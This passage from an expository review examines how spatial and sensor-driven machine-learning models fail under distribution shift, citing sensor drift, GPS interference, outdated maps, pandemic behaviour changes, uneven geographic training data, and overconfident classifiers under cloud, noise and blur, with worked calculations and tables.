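*Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing* (Dong, Li and Yajima, 2026) updates a network after each reading without labels, treating the network's top prediction as the correct answer. In simulations of gradual drift, random drift, failing sensors and abrupt changes, this worked better than versions without the full adaptation. On the 36-month data, though, the comparison with older methods uses only the gas on which each method did best, so it can't rule out a failure like the one on acetaldehyde. Training on the network's own predictions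 is also risky, because once drift has made ethanol readings look like acetone, the network will be trained to label them acetone.

A higher score on the same data may come from an easier test. *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026) reports accuracies of 85 to 89% for several classifiers on the 36-month data, far above the figures from Schaller and Landers. The study tested the classifiers on each batch in turn after training them on the other nine, so for most batches they had learned from both younger and older sensors, which is possible only in hindsight. The study also withheld one gas at a time and measured how well the classifiers could recognise it as unknown, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A method based on distance to the known classes scored 0.97 on a separate set of measurements from diseased acorns, but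 only 0.63 on the ageing gas sensors. With six gases to compare, the differences between methods were not statistically significant.

The results also hold for a newer set of sensors. Wörner, Eimler and Pein-Hackelbusch (2025), in *Long-term drift behavior in metal oxide gas sensor arrays*, recorded three substances over 12 months with a commercial 62-sensor electronic nose, partly because some older datasets lacked experimental detail. *LDAC-Net* (2026) reports that four standard networks were 43 to 59% accurate on the raw readings from this dataset. Subtracting an earlier reading from each reading, which would also remove the river gauge's offset, improved three of the networks and made the fourth worse. The network that *LDAC-Net* proposes learns how far back the subtracted reading should be, and it was 71% accurate.

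Drift can even make a classifier look better than it is. Vergara and colleagues recorded another well-known collection, published in 2013, in a wind tunnel, with the gases presented in separate blocks of time. *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations* reports that the sensors' readings before any gas arrived were largely enough to tell which gas would follow. A classifier could therefore score well by recognising the week of the recording, but it would fail if the gases came in a different order.

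### Radio signals as a second kind of stream

Tziouvaras, Fortuna and colleagues (2025), in *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications*, studied two models that use radio signal strength. One locates a device from Bluetooth signals, and the other classifies a wireless link as healthy or as having a particular fault. New transmitters, different phones and changing habits can all alter the signals. When this happens, the location model keeps producing positions with no error message, and the operator can check a position only by sending someone to measure it.

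The experiment tested only semantic shift, in which new data belongs to classes the model wasn't trained on. The location data came from 25 places, and the researchers trained a model on 10 of them. They made 30 new batches, and in every third batch 10 to 55% of the measurements came from places outside the original ten. The model wrongly assigns a device in any of those places to one of the ten it was trained on. The link model was trained on three of five classes, so it could only classify the two new kinds of fault as one of those three.

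The researchers also built two detectors that warn when a model needs retraining, without using correct answers for the new data. On the location data, one caught nine of the ten altered batches and the other caught eight, and neither raised a false alarm on the other 20 batches. The best older method caught seven, with three false alarms. On the link data, one of the new detectors made no mistakes, but there were only eight batches. Every altered batch contained entirely new classes, so the experiment does not show whether the detectors would detect a transmitter slowly losing power.

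### When an odd reading matters to the whole machine

Sensors usually supply data to a larger machine, and a wrong reading does not always lead to a wrong action. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, argue that developers should consider how an unfamiliar input affects the whole robot as well as the model that receives it. Their example is a delivery drone with a camera. Failing to recognise a distant bird of an unfamiliar species probably has no consequences, but missing a nearby tree may cause a crash, even though both errors count the same in a detector's accuracy score.

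The same error rate can also be more dangerous when the errors come in succession. Suppose the drone sees a tree in five successive camera frames before it has to turn, and needs to recognise it in only one of them. If the detector misses 10% of trees at random, independently in each frame, the chance of five misses in a row is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If it instead misses every tree on the 10% of flights that take place at night and none on the others, it still misses 10% overall, but the chance of five misses on a night flight is 100%. Sinha and colleagues, who don't use these numbers, argue that sporadic errors may be tolerable, while a change such as nightfall causes persistent errors. Ordinary test sets mix images from many trips and kinds of weather, but a vehicle on a particular trip mostly meets one kind.

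Sensor drift is a persistent error. Averaging more readings from the river gauge reduces random noise but leaves the 20-centimetre offset unchanged.

Adding another type of sensor can help or hurt a model. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) reviews models that run alongside a machine and use live readings to guide its operation. Such a model may combine vibration, temperature and cutting force, so that one sensor makes up for noise or gaps in another. But the sensors may sample at different rates, a failure can remove one type of reading, and combining the readings can amplify the noise from a bad sensor. If one sensor fails, a model trained on all three readings may do worse than a simpler model trained on only the remaining two.

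The machine also needs a safe fallback once it detects the problem. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a drone with an unreliable detector could land, but note that it must not land on a busy road. A river authority has an easier task because it can send someone to check the river if the gauge fails.

### When the position is wrong

Phones, ships and aircraft get their positions mainly from satellite navigation systems such as GPS. Interference can block the signals, leaving a gap in the data, or replace them with false signals that give a plausible but wrong position.

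GPS interference has become common. The International Air Transport Association reported in June 2025 that aircraft lost GPS signals 220% more often in 2024 than in 2021. Six countries around the Baltic Sea told the UN's aviation agency that interference had affected almost 123,000 flights in the first four months of 2025. At sea, the maritime data company Windward counted more than 1,100 affected ships in and around the Gulf on 28 February 2026, when US and Israeli strikes on Iran began. Some of them appeared to be at airports or on Iranian land.

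A false position can cause errors in several systems at once. An aircraft's terrain alarm compares the position with a map of the ground, so it can sound a warning to climb when there is no mountain nearby. GPS also supplies the time, so the aircraft's clock may go wrong. On shore, a model that predicts when ships will reach port will give a wrong arrival time for a ship that seems to have jumped inland. If a model has learned to link silence with crews hiding something, it may flag a whole fleet that has only lost its signal.

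Large jumps in reported position are easy to catch with a speed check. A ship whose reported position moves 200 kilometres in ten minutes would have to be travelling at 1,200 kilometres an hour. A false position that moves away from the true one at walking pace passes the same check, much as slow drift goes unnoticed in a gas sensor.

It is hard to prove that interference caused a particular accident. When the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near Jeddah in May 2025, analysts suspected false GPS positions. A month later, two tankers, *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn*, collided near the Strait of Hormuz during heavy interference, but the energy ministry of the United Arab Emirates said early information suggested that one of the crews had made a misjudgement. Interference in the area is a possible cause of an accident, but investigators still have to establish what the crew saw and did.

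### When the map is out of date

A route planner can have the correct position and still give a wrong route if its map is out of date. In a lawsuit filed in North Carolina in 2023, a family alleges that Google Maps directed a driver across a bridge that had collapsed nine years earlier. For a planner that relies on a stored map, a bridge collapse is a concept shift, as the new reservoir was for the flood model.

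An old map can also corrupt new data. Suppose a bypass opens 30 metres from a village street and isn't on the map yet. Traffic software usually assigns each phone to the nearest road on its map, so it assigns the fast traffic on the bypass to the village street, even though every phone reported its position correctly. Traffic on that street then appears to move at 90 kilometres an hour, and a navigation app that uses these speeds will start sending drivers through the village.

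### When people behave differently

Traffic worldwide fell by up to half when lockdowns began in early 2020, Johann Lau, a product manager at Google, wrote in *Google Maps 101* (2020). Google Maps predicts travel times by combining live traffic with past patterns, and patterns from before the lockdowns no longer applied. Google changed its models to give priority to patterns from the previous two to four weeks.

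A calculation shows why that helps. Suppose a Monday commute took 20 minutes before the lockdown and takes 12 during it. After four weeks of lockdown, the average over the past 52 Mondays is still (48 × 20 + 4 × 12) / 52 = 19.4 minutes, while the average over the last four is 12, which is correct. But when habits are stable, a short window is a disadvantage because one unusual day can distort the average. If an accident makes one of those four Mondays take 40 minutes, the four-week average rises to 19, while the 52-week average hardly moves. A developer can't choose the best window without knowing how suddenly people's habits will change.

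Forecasts of what people would buy also failed. *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models* (Will Douglas Heaven, 2020) describes a supplier of sauces to shops in India whose automatic stock system broke down when customers began ordering in bulk and its sales forecasts no longer matched what was selling. In both cases the cause is well established, because the change in behaviour was very large and coincided with the lockdowns.

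The evidence is weaker for an often-repeated story about navigation apps and wildfires. In December 2017, as fires burned around Los Angeles, the *Los Angeles Times* reported that the city's police had asked drivers to stop using these apps. The police said the apps were steering people towards streets with less traffic in neighbourhoods that were on fire.

The explanation fits how route planning works. The software estimates the time for each stretch of road by dividing its length by the speed of traffic, then picks the route with the lowest total. On an ordinary evening, traffic moves quickly on an empty street, so the software favors it. If the street is empty because residents have fled a fire, drivers should be sent elsewhere, but the app can't distinguish the two cases unless someone has reported the fire or the road closure to it.

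The police warning is good evidence that the problem was real enough to worry the people managing the evacuation. It doesn't show how many drivers the apps sent towards the flames, or how much of the problem was due to low traffic and how much to missing closure notices. Comparing the apps' routing records from that week with the times each closure reached them could answer both questions.

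## Whether spatial and sensor-driven models are more exposed than others

Evacuated streets, unfamiliar wheat fields and ageing gas sensors all caused errors in models that take their inputs from the physical world. These examples don't show whether such models produce more unforeseen outputs than others, such as a model that sorts news stories by topic. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group calls the risks of AI for maps and satellite images "unique to spatial AI" and the failures subtle and often silent, but it doesn't compare spatial AI with other models.

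The argument that spatial and sensor-driven models are more exposed than others has five premises. All five are at least partly true of these models, but it is harder to say whether they are any less true of other models.

### 1. Training data come from a few well-surveyed places, but people use the models worldwide

WorldCereal, a project that maps the world's crops, has about 1.3 million points labelled as cropland or non-cropland, from 176 countries. According to *Deploying Geospatial Foundation Models in the Real World* (2025), 40% of these points lie in the United States, Spain and Belgium, which have well under a tenth of the world's land. The 255,000 points that are also labelled by crop type are even more unevenly spread.

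The gap is even wider between individual regions. *Crop Mapping Evaluation under Sampling Bias* (2026) lists 23,462 labelled crop parcels for Bouches-du-Rhône, a single French département. Its largest Kenyan dataset has 2,478 labels, and its smallest has 296, which people collected on foot with a GPS app. For *Invariant Features for Global Crop Type Classification* (2025), researchers gathered the high-quality public crop maps available to them, which came from eight countries, none in Africa.

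Test data have the same gaps. *EO-Gym* (2026), a training environment for AI agents that analyse satellite images, has 837 test tasks with a known location, of which ten are in Africa. An agent could fail all ten and lose only 1.2 points on its overall score.

But collections of ordinary photographs are just as uneven. *No Classification without Representation* (2017) found that almost a third of a sample from Open Images, a large public collection, came from the United States, and 60% from six countries in North America and Europe. Over 67% of the landmark photographs used in *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) came from Europe and 1.1% from Africa, compared with 2.9% from Africa in EO-Gym's training data. Text datasets have this problem too. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) cites an analysis in which well-known question-answering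 datasets over-represented wealthy and English-speaking countries.

Uneven data therefore don't set spatial models apart, but the way people use these models might. A photo app receives pictures from its own users, who probably live mostly in places like those in the training photos. *Mission Critical* (Rolf, Klemmer and colleagues, 2024) points out that a mapping model usually has to label every pixel of a region. At 10 metres per pixel, the world's land takes nearly 1.5 trillion pixels. A model that maps all of it gives an answer for every village in Chad, even where nobody has ever labelled a field. In *Unbox Responsible GeoAI*, Li and Knoblauch (2026) expect a model trained mainly on American or European buildings to miss informal settlements in sub-Saharan Africa.

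The shortage is also harder to fix. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave et al., 2020) tested 204 photo classifiers and found that training on more varied data was the only measure that helped against several natural shifts. For crop maps, that means varied labels as well as varied images. *GeoMeld* (2026) was designed to sample about 2.5 million points around the world, with extra points in Africa, South America and Asia, but someone would still have to identify what is growing at each one.

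### 2. The right answer for the same input differs by place and time

Jain (2026), in *The Critical Challenges of GeoAI*, argues that models do badly in new regions because terrain, climate, land use and human behaviour change what a spatial pattern means. It is a position paper and reports no measurements, but *WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets for studying distribution shift, does. In one of the datasets, a model estimates household wealth from satellite images. The correlation between estimated and surveyed wealth was 0.60 when the training data included the test countries and 0.45 when it didn't. A metal roof may be a sign of wealth in one country and ordinary in another, which would be concept shift. Some of the drop may also come from buildings and landscapes that the model had never seen.

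The same thing happens in data with no geography. *TabDivER* (2026) deals with models for tabular data (rows and columns, such as a company's customer records). In industrial tables, the correct answers for similar rows change over the years, so a model that looks up similar past cases can pick outdated ones. Text changes too, and Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) note in *Wild-Time* that papers about attacks on neural networks used to belong mainly to computer security and later spread into machine learning.

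In a more alarming case from medicine, *From Adults to Children* (2026) tested chest X-ray models trained on adults. The score was the percentage chance that a model would rate a random patient with a condition higher than one without it, so guessing would score 50. One model scored 81 on adults but 39 on children, which is worse than guessing.

Spatial models even have an advantage here, because a satellite image normally comes with a record of its place, date and instrument. Hossain, Vaghasiya and colleagues (2026), in *FairRSFM*, used each image's coordinates and a map of the world's biomes (large zones such as desert or boreal forest) to sort images into six ecological groups. They then removed the differences between groups from Prithvi's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent each image. On one land-cover task, this raised Prithvi's score in its worst-performing group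 from 46 to 50, though the benefit varied with the model and the task. Rao and Rolf (2025), in *Using Multiple Input Modalities Can Improve Data-Efficiency*, gave models other geographic data alongside the images. The added data helped most when there were few labels or the test locations were outside the training area.

Adding location to a model's input can turn a concept shift into a covariate shift, as adding the surrounding landscape did for the dark desert pixel. But coordinates in Chad are of little use to a model that has no labels from similar places, so the first premise limits this remedy.

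### 3. The instrument changes independently of the world

Inputs to sensor-driven models can change even when the thing being measured does not. Sentinel-2's stored values jumped in January 2022 although nothing had changed on the ground, and the electronic nose's sensors aged while the gases they measured stayed the same. A model that reads news stories avoids this problem because it has no physical sensor to degrade.

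Hospitals, however, also use many instruments. *Benchmarking the Domain Gap* (2026) lists causes of change in medical images that include equipment, site, protocol and image processing. In *WILDS*, a model for detecting tumours in tissue slides was 93% accurate on slides from the hospitals in its training data and 70% accurate on slides from another hospital. For data in tables, the software that fills them in can act as an instrument. *WILDS* cites a study in which accuracy fell after a switch from one electronic patient-record system to another.

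There is also a case that satellite imagery is unusually safe in this respect, because satellites photograph the ground from a fixed height, at regular intervals and in known wavelengths. The supplier announced the change of January 2022 in advance, and users could correct it with one subtraction. Changes in human behaviour come with no published correction. Yao and colleagues describe a model that estimated flu cases from web searches. It worked remarkably well in 2008, but in 2013 it predicted double the true number.

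This objection holds for a well-run satellite if users read the supplier's announcements, but not for a river gauge that slips down its post, because nobody announces that. The physics of GPS is stable when nobody interferes with the signal, but location data mostly record what people do, and they changed within days during the 2020 lockdowns. The inputs to spatial and sensor-driven models therefore range from some of the steadiest a model can have to some of the least steady.

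### 4. The truth arrives late or never

Users flag some of a spam filter's mistakes within minutes by moving messages out of the junk folder, but a crop map gets no such feedback. Rolf and colleagues explain that a true label usually requires a site visit, so these labels are expensive, few and clustered. WorldCereal's labels ran from 2017 to 2021, so the newest were about four years old when *Deploying Geospatial Foundation Models in the Real World* described them in 2025.

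The reference labels used to check a map are often another interpretation of satellite images. For *How accurate are existing land cover maps for agriculture in Sub-Saharan Africa?* (2023), trained annotators studied monthly images of each point and kept only the points on which they all agreed. Kenya had 573 such points for the year from February 2019, and only 36 were cropland. If a map correctly marked 27 of those 36, its detection rate would be 75%, but with so few points the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way. Dropping the disputed points probably also makes the maps look more accurate than they are, since places that confuse trained people are likely to confuse models.

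Not every model has this delay, though. A navigation app can record the true travel time when the driver arrives, and a flood forecast for tomorrow can be checked against the river level the next day. But that check can miss an error if the same faulty gauge supplies both the forecast's input and the level used to check it. If the gauge reads 20 centimetres too high, a forecast that is 20 centimetres too high will look correct.

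People in some other fields wait just as long to find out whether a prediction was right, or never find out. A lender that rejects an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid. Map-makers can at least inspect the output for errors. Rolf and colleagues point out that viewing a model's outputs together as a map can reveal failures that a list of separate photo labels would hide. For example, if a forest ends in a perfectly straight line where two satellite images meet, something is clearly wrong. But inspection finds only errors that look odd. It would miss a model labelling every wheat field as corn, because the result would look like a map of a corn-growing region.

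The fourth premise applies strongly to maps of crops, soil or poverty, but only weakly to traffic. Where it holds, it worsens the problems the other premises describe, because an error that nobody can check stays in the map and in whatever people calculate from it.

### 5. Errors cluster

Neighbouring pixels share the same soil, haze and crop calendar, so a condition that causes a model to misclassify one pixel often causes the same error on many pixels around it. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether errors are clustered in this way. Suppose a country has 100 districts of 1,000 fields each, and a drought has killed the crops on every field in ten of them. The government sends relief to any district where a satellite-based map shows at least half the fields as failed. The map misses 1,000 of the 10,000 failed fields and classifies every other field correctly, so its accuracy is 99% wherever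 the missed fields are. If they are spread evenly across the ten districts, all ten get relief, but if they are all in one district, that district gets none.

| | Errors spread over the ten districts | Errors all in one district |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 99% | 99% |
| Failed fields found | 90% | 90% |
| Failed fields shown in each drought district | 900 of 1,000 | 1,000 in nine districts, 0 in the tenth |
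| Drought districts that get relief | 10 | 9 |

In the second case, a whole district gets nothing, and its farmers can't borrow from neighbours whose crops failed too. If the government instead used the map to pay each farmer separately, 1,000 fields would go without payment in both cases. The extra harm comes from both the errors and how people use the map.

Clustered errors can also be harder to find. Suppose inspectors choose five of the 100 districts at random and check 50 fields in each. If the errors are spread out, the inspectors have about a 41% chance of finding at least one error. If all the errors are in one district, the chance is 5%. Checking a few districts thoroughly is cheaper than visiting many, but it is more likely to miss clustered errors.

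Measured scores vary by region. On one land-cover test, Hossain and colleagues found that Prithvi scored 91 overall but averaged 84 in the worst ecological group. On a crop-mapping test in South Africa, it scored 27 overall and 18 in the driest group. A low regional score doesn't prove that distribution shift is the cause, because some regions are harder to predict. For example, *WILDS* examined models that predicted whether pedestrians stopped by New York police were carrying a weapon. Accuracy differed greatly between locations, and training a model specifically on the worst ones didn't reduce the gap.

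The evidence is thinner for whole fleets. The GPS interference around the Gulf in February 2026 reached many ships at once, but the data company Windward counted the ships that received bad inputs, which doesn't show how many models produced bad outputs.

Other models' errors also cluster, though not by location. In *WILDS*, a model that flags abusive comments was 92% accurate on average but 56% accurate on the worst group of comments. Language models from different companies can also share a weakness. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on groups of four closely related questions. In one group, 15 of the models failed the same question, while the other three questions caused hardly any trouble. Geographic clusters are arguably easier to deal with, because every output has coordinates. *GeoBS* (2025) scores how unevenly a model's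 errors are spread across the world and maps them. Such a map requires correct answers from all over the world, which again are scarcest where the model is most likely to fail.

### Comparisons across kinds of data

Few studies have tested spatial models and other models in the same way. The closest is *Wild-Time*, in which Yao and colleagues trained models on older data and tested them on data from both the same period and later years. The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for deaths in hospital, which are scored with the same measure as the chest X-rays.

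| Task | Training period | Later years | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of pupils in school yearbook photos | 98.0 | 79.5 | 18.5 |
| Deaths in hospital, from patient records | 90.9 | 72.9 | 18.0 |
| Return to hospital within 15 days | 73.0 | 61.3 | 11.7 |
| Topic of a news headline | 79.4 | 70.4 | 9.0 |
| Research field, from a paper's title | 53.8 | 45.9 | 7.8 |
| Land use, from satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 4.0 |

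The satellite model lost the least accuracy, the opposite of what we would expect from the exposure argument. But its test images came from only the two years after training ended, while the yearbook test photos covered four decades. The satellite training and test images also both covered all the major regions, so the test didn't measure how the model would perform in a new part of the world. And Yao and colleagues chose datasets in which accuracy dropped substantially, so the table can't show how much accuracy would be lost on a typical task of each kind.

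*WILDS* used an earlier version of the same satellite data and reported accuracy for the worst region instead of the average. Accuracy there was 49% when the training data included images from the test period and 32% when it didn't. This 16-point gap is more than twice the 7.5 points that a code-completion model lost on unfamiliar projects, but well below the 23 points for the tumour slides. These figures don't support a ranking either, because one is for a worst region while the others are averages, and the team again chose datasets with large drops.

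Studies of tabular data suggest that other kinds of shift can reduce performance more than a change of place. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) used three datasets and found that models lost the least performance under a geographic shift, in data on voting, and the most under a socioeconomic shift, in data on lead exposure in children. Each kind of shift was represented by only one dataset, so the ranking could easily be due to which datasets were chosen. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) covered 15 tasks and found that performance tended to drop more where the frequencies of the correct answers had changed more.

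*Humanity's First Exam* found that image-reading is the main weakness of current language models, though this may not settle whether spatial models are more exposed than others. Its 544 questions are easy for most people, and one involves counting the coffee mugs that have no steam rising from them. Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped little with vision. When Kelly and colleagues lowered the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the share of question groups that it got right on every try fell by 42 percentage points in mathematics and algorithmic tasks, but by only 3 in vision.

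None of this measures distribution shift, since these were ordinary questions about ordinary pictures. The 73% also depends on the mix of questions. Of these, 58% included images, and the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development. The results can't be applied to a crop-mapping model that wasn't trained on everyday photos.

On the exam's candidate questions, people did best on vision (84% correct) and worst on mathematics (76%), while the models did best on mathematics (98%) and worst on vision (83%). The two groups answered different sets of questions, so only the order of the subjects can be compared, and it is reversed. A developer who picks test images that look difficult to a person may therefore leave out the ones a model will fail, and so not foresee those failures.

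### Different ways to fail, and how to compare the rates

The five premises show that spatial and sensor-driven models can fail in some ways that text models mostly can't. A supplier can add an offset to every image overnight, a gauge can slip down its post, and a wrong crop map can go unchecked for years. The premises don't show that these models fail more often. EarthShift reports a loss of around 20%, but *Wild-Time*, where most of the tasks have nothing to do with maps, also reports an average drop of 20%.

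To find out whether these models are more exposed, researchers would first need to separate the effect of the shift from the difficulty of the new data. *WILDS* describes a way to do this with a model that finds heads of wheat in photographs. The model scored 50 when it was trained on European fields and tested on North American ones. It scored 63 on the same kind of test when the training data included some of the North American photographs, so the shift lowered the score by about 13 or 14 points. Suppose the first model had scored 75 in Europe. The total drop would then have been 25 points, nearly half of it because North American wheat heads are harder to find, perhaps because the wheat grows more densely.

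The comparison would apply this method to satellite, sensor, medical, tabular and text models that organisations already use. Researchers would choose the models at random, rather than look for large drops in performance, and test each one a year after release. For every model, they would count the wrong outputs per 100 beyond the number its developer's tests had predicted, and record how long those errors went unnoticed. If map and text models both made five extra errors per 100, but operators found the text errors within a week and the map errors after two years, the map's users would have received about 100 times as many wrong outputs for the same daily use. New labels for the maps would be the main expense, since someone would have to visit the fields.

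## Why a wrong output can carry high confidence

Most classifiers attach a probability to every answer. When the input becomes unfamiliar, that probability often falls too little, and sometimes it rises. A map user who can't visit the fields therefore can't rely on it to identify the doubtful parts of the map.

### From scores to probabilities

A neural-network classifier first computes a score for each class, and a function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. If z₁, z₂ and so on are the scores,

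probability of class k = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

The model outputs the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Suppose a land-cover model scores an image 4 for water, 2 for cropland and 1 for forest. The exponentials of these scores are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7, so the model outputs water with a confidence of 54.6 / 64.7, or 84%.

Softmax depends only on the differences between the scores, so adding 10 to all three would still give 84%. The formula doesn't include how far the image is from the training images. Confidence is low only when the top classes have similar scores, which happens near the boundary between them. An image can be unlike anything in the training set and still lie far from every boundary.

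Training also pushes confidence up. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its training penalty by assigning higher probabilities to those answers, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues explain in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). The networks they tested were more accurate than those of a decade earlier, but were often overconfident even on images similar to their training data.

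In one common type of network, confidence approaches 100% as inputs move far from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its scores follow a straight-line formula. If we keep multiplying an input by ever larger numbers, it eventually stays in one region, where the gaps between the scores keep growing. In the land-cover example, doubling the scores to 8, 4 and 2 would raise the confidence to 98%, and tripling them would raise it to 99.7%. The proof covers almost every direction in which inputs can be scaled and needs only a mild condition on the network.

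Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum. It fits more closely the case of a river gauge that sends the code 99,999 for a missing depth. The problem also depends on the network's design. In a radial basis function network, the scores depend on the distance to the training examples, and far from them all classes get nearly equal probabilities. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding an extra class of a particular form also prevents arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data.

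### Random forests outside their data

Models that predict a number, such as the carbon content of soil, can have the same problem. Many environmental maps come from random forests, which average the outputs of hundreds of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a place, such as whether its warmest month exceeds 24 °C, and outputs the average value of the training examples with the same results. Analysts often use the spread among the trees to calculate a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability.

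The first figure in Meyer and Pebesma (2020), *Predicting into unknown space?*, compares such intervals with those of a linear regression. Outside the range of the training data, the regression's interval keeps widening, but the forest's stays the same width. If the hottest training place reached 30 °C, no tree has a split that separates 30 °C from 45 °C, so each tree gives the same output for two places that differ only in temperature, and the spread across trees is the same too. The regression's interval can also be wrong, because the linear relationship may not hold beyond the training data.

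Meyer and Pebesma also simulated a map of Europe so that they knew the true value everywhere. The spread of predictions among 500 trees did not match the pattern of the true errors, but an index based on distance from the training data matched it fairly well.

### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence agrees with how often it is right. Formally, for every confidence level p,

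P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p

Of 100 answers given with 80% confidence, about 80 should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, the developer sorts N test answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it, n:

ECE = sum over bins of (n / N) × |accuracy − mean confidence|

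The table applies this to made-up results for 1,000 clear images and 1,000 cloudy ones.

| Images | Confidence bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.4–0.6 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.002 |
| Clear | 0.6–0.8 | 200 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.010 |
| Clear | 0.8–1.0 | 700 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.028 |
| Cloudy | 0.4–0.6 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.060 |
| Cloudy | 0.6–0.8 | 300 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.120 |
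| Cloudy | 0.8–1.0 | 500 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.260 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.04 for the clear images and 0.44 for the cloudy ones. On the cloudy images the model is overconfident, with an average confidence of 77% and an accuracy of 33%.

The choice of bins can affect the ECE, particularly with a small test set, as Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) note in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* A low ECE can also hide a serious failure. Suppose the flood detector from the worked example of label shift gives every answer with 90% confidence. It is right 90% of the time however many scenes are flooded, so its ECE is always zero. But when floods are rare and only 32% of its alarms are right, 90% confidence in an alarm is far too high. *Geospatial foundation models and deep learning for climate resilience* (2026) warns that an overall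 figure may conceal poor calibration for rare but serious outcomes. It recommends checking flood maps on events or regions held out of training, at the probability thresholds that trigger action.

### Sixteen encoders under cloud, noise and blur

Developers of geospatial foundation models have rarely measured calibration. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues searched the 152 papers that Corley and colleagues had audited and found none that reported a calibration score for its model.

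They then tested 16 encoders. An encoder is the part of a model that turns an image into an embedding. Eight of the 16 were trained on satellite or aerial images, seven on ordinary photographs, and one was an untrained baseline that applies random filters. The researchers froze every encoder, leaving its internal numbers unchanged, and trained only a small layer on top, called a head. They used four datasets for classifying whole images and five for labelling each pixel (clouds, land cover, field boundaries and buildings).

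The researchers trained the heads on clean images and tested them on images with simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur, each at five severities. Cloud covered about 20% of the image at the lowest severity and all of it at the highest. They tested cloud only on whole-image classification because one of the pixel datasets includes real clouds as a class. The table gives averages over the four classification datasets.

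| Condition | Accuracy, all 16 encoders | ECE, satellite-pretrained | ECE, photo-pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Cloud, severity 3 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Cloud, severity 5 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Sensor noise, severity 3 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Sensor noise, severity 5 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Motion blur, severity 3 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Motion blur, severity 5 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

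Nearly every model became overconfident, and more so as the corruption got worse. Low accuracy is expected under full cloud cover, since little of the ground may be visible, but a calibrated model would have lowered its confidence to match. The two groups were almost equally well calibrated on clean images, but the satellite-pretrained models had the larger average expected calibration error (ECE) at every severity of all three corruptions.

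A developer could not have picked the best-calibrated model for cloudy images by testing on clean ones. Lehmann and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently two rankings put pairs of models in the same order. It is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.07 between the calibration rankings on clean images and at cloud severity 3. Of the 120 possible pairs among the 16 encoders, about 64 kept their order and 56 swapped. Swin-Tiny, a photo-pretrained encoder, had the highest expected calibration error (ECE) of all 16 on clean images (0.064) and the lowest at cloud severity 3 (0.09).

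The accuracy ranking held up better under cloud (tau = 0.39) but not under sensor noise (tau = 0.05 at severity 3). With only 16 encoders, each of these values is imprecise. Agreement with the clean ranking fell as severity rose in all three kinds of corruption, which is better evidence than any single value.

Testing on moderately cloudy images would have helped much more, because the calibration rankings at cloud severities 3 and 5 had a rank correlation (tau) of 0.72. Results under cloud may not carry over to other image problems, though, since Swin-Tiny was only average under motion blur.

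### Why satellite pretraining might make overconfidence worse

Lehmann and colleagues suggest that satellite-pretrained encoders are too rigid. If an embedding barely changes when the image gets worse, the head receives almost the same input as before, so its confidence is unlikely to fall much. To test this, they compared how each encoder arranged the same images relative to one another before and after corruption, on a scale where 1 means the arrangement is unchanged. The satellite-pretrained encoders averaged about 0.82 and the photo-pretrained ones 0.61.

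In about 14% of the test images for satellite-pretrained encoders and 6% for the others, the embedding moved more than the median, yet the model still misclassified the image with over 90% confidence. Across encoders, more rigid embeddings went with a larger rise in ECE in all 15 combinations of corruption and severity, but the link was statistically significant in only six. The 15 results are not independent because they come from the same encoders.

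The researchers call this evidence correlational because they compared existing encoders without changing how rigid any of them were. Panopticon, a satellite-pretrained encoder, is a counterexample because its embeddings were rigid (0.79) but it had the smallest share of these confident errors, about 3%. The two groups also differ in architecture, size and training method. Developers often train photo models on deliberately blurred and recoloured images, which could have prepared them for this test. The lack of cloudy images in much satellite pretraining can't fully explain the gap, which also appeared under blur and noise.

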